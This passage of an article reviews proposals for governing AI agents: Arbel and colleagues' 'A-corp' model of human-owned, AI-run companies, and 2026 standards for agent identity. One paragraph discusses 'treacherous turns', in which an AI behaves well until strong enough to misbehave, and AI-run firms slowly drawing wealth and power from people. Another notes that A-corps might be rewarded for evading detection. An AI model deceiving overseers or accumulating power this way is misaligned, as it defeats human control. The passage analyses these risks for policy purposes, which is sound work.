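Arbel and colleagues worry about harms that no owner could foresee, and about owners who are abroad, dead or bankrupt. They also doubt that training gives developers precise control over an agent's goals. They compare it to training a puppy, which may learn not to urinate in the living room but think the bedroom is allowed. An owner who checked every decision would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

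One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The owners would give an AI manager a digital certificate, and a contract or payment would count as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could give other agents limited permissions, such as the right to spend $500. Everything the company did would be traceable to its human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

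Arbel and colleagues expect shared property to sort agents into groups with common goals. Agents need money and computing power for almost anything they want to do, so a manager has good reason not to share control of these resources with agents that might use them for something else. In their earlier twins example, Anna would give Betty her bank card only if they wanted the same things. Managers will sometimes choose badly, but companies that do so often will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving company to behave like a single actor with stable goals and to be deterred by fines, which take away resources it needs.

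Suppose the company with 20 purchasing agents set up one A-corp for head office and another for the factory. If a head office agent posted false ratings, the marketplace could fine the head office A-corp without penalizing the factory's agents. The agents in charge at head office would then have a reason to stop that agent.

This depends on agents that last long enough, and plan far enough ahead, to act to protect their company's money. An agent that exists for ten minutes may not. Competition could reward A-corps for avoiding detection as well as for sensible management. An owner could also create 20 A-corps with $100 each, leaving a victim almost nothing to collect unless the owner was also at fault. Lawmakers would need to set minimum assets or require insurance, and the marketplace would still have to count the 20 A-corps together when applying a spending limit.

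One objection that Arbel and colleagues discuss comes from the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argued for a ban on companies run by algorithms because such companies would mainly be useful for crime and could move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can make access to American markets and computing power conditional on following the rules. Another objection is that they treat software as if it were human. They can answer that their argument is practical and requires only that agents respond to incentives, not that they are conscious.

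Arbel and colleagues also consider "treacherous turns", in which an AI system behaves well only until it is strong enough to misbehave, and the risk that AI-run companies gradually take wealth and power away from people. Fines are a weak defence against either, because a system that expects to escape the law has no reason to fear them, and a company can become too powerful without breaking any rule. A-corps remain a proposal, and Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough.

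### Official standards in 2026

In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the standards and rules that might apply to the identity of AI agents. They found that none covered an agent's whole life, from registration to retirement.

| Standard or document | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency | Five areas to work on | Guidance on how to put them into practice |
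| AIMS, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF | A design that combines existing standards | Finished security sections |
| SPIFFE, already in wide technical use | Short-lived credentials that identify a running program | Rules on what the program may do |
| OAuth 2.0 | A way to pass authority to one agent | A way to verify longer chains |
| The EU's eIDAS 2.0 regulation | Digital identity wallets | A design for agents as well as citizens |

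The concept paper came from NIST's cybersecurity centre. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation started a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and Singapore published a governance framework for agents in January. But the United States had no federal law on AI identity in April, and Otsuka and colleagues found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents. Blockchain standards were not much further along, as only two of 13 Ethereum standards written specifically for AI agents were final, according to *Toward Web 4.0*.

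Later work describes the same gaps. In August, Reid and colleagues were still looking for a trusted issuer. In October, Ramil and colleagues wrote that no existing framework combined distinguishing people from agents, tying an agent's identity to the model it was running, and holding a person responsible.

Many companies haven't yet taken the simpler step of giving each agent its own identity. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations do this, while 45.6% run agents on shared access keys. If a company's 20 agents all use one key, a supplier can tell which company is buying but not which agent placed the order. It can add up their spending, but it can't suspend just the agent that caused the trouble. A marketplace can fix this without waiting for an official standard by requiring a separate key for each agent as a condition of membership.
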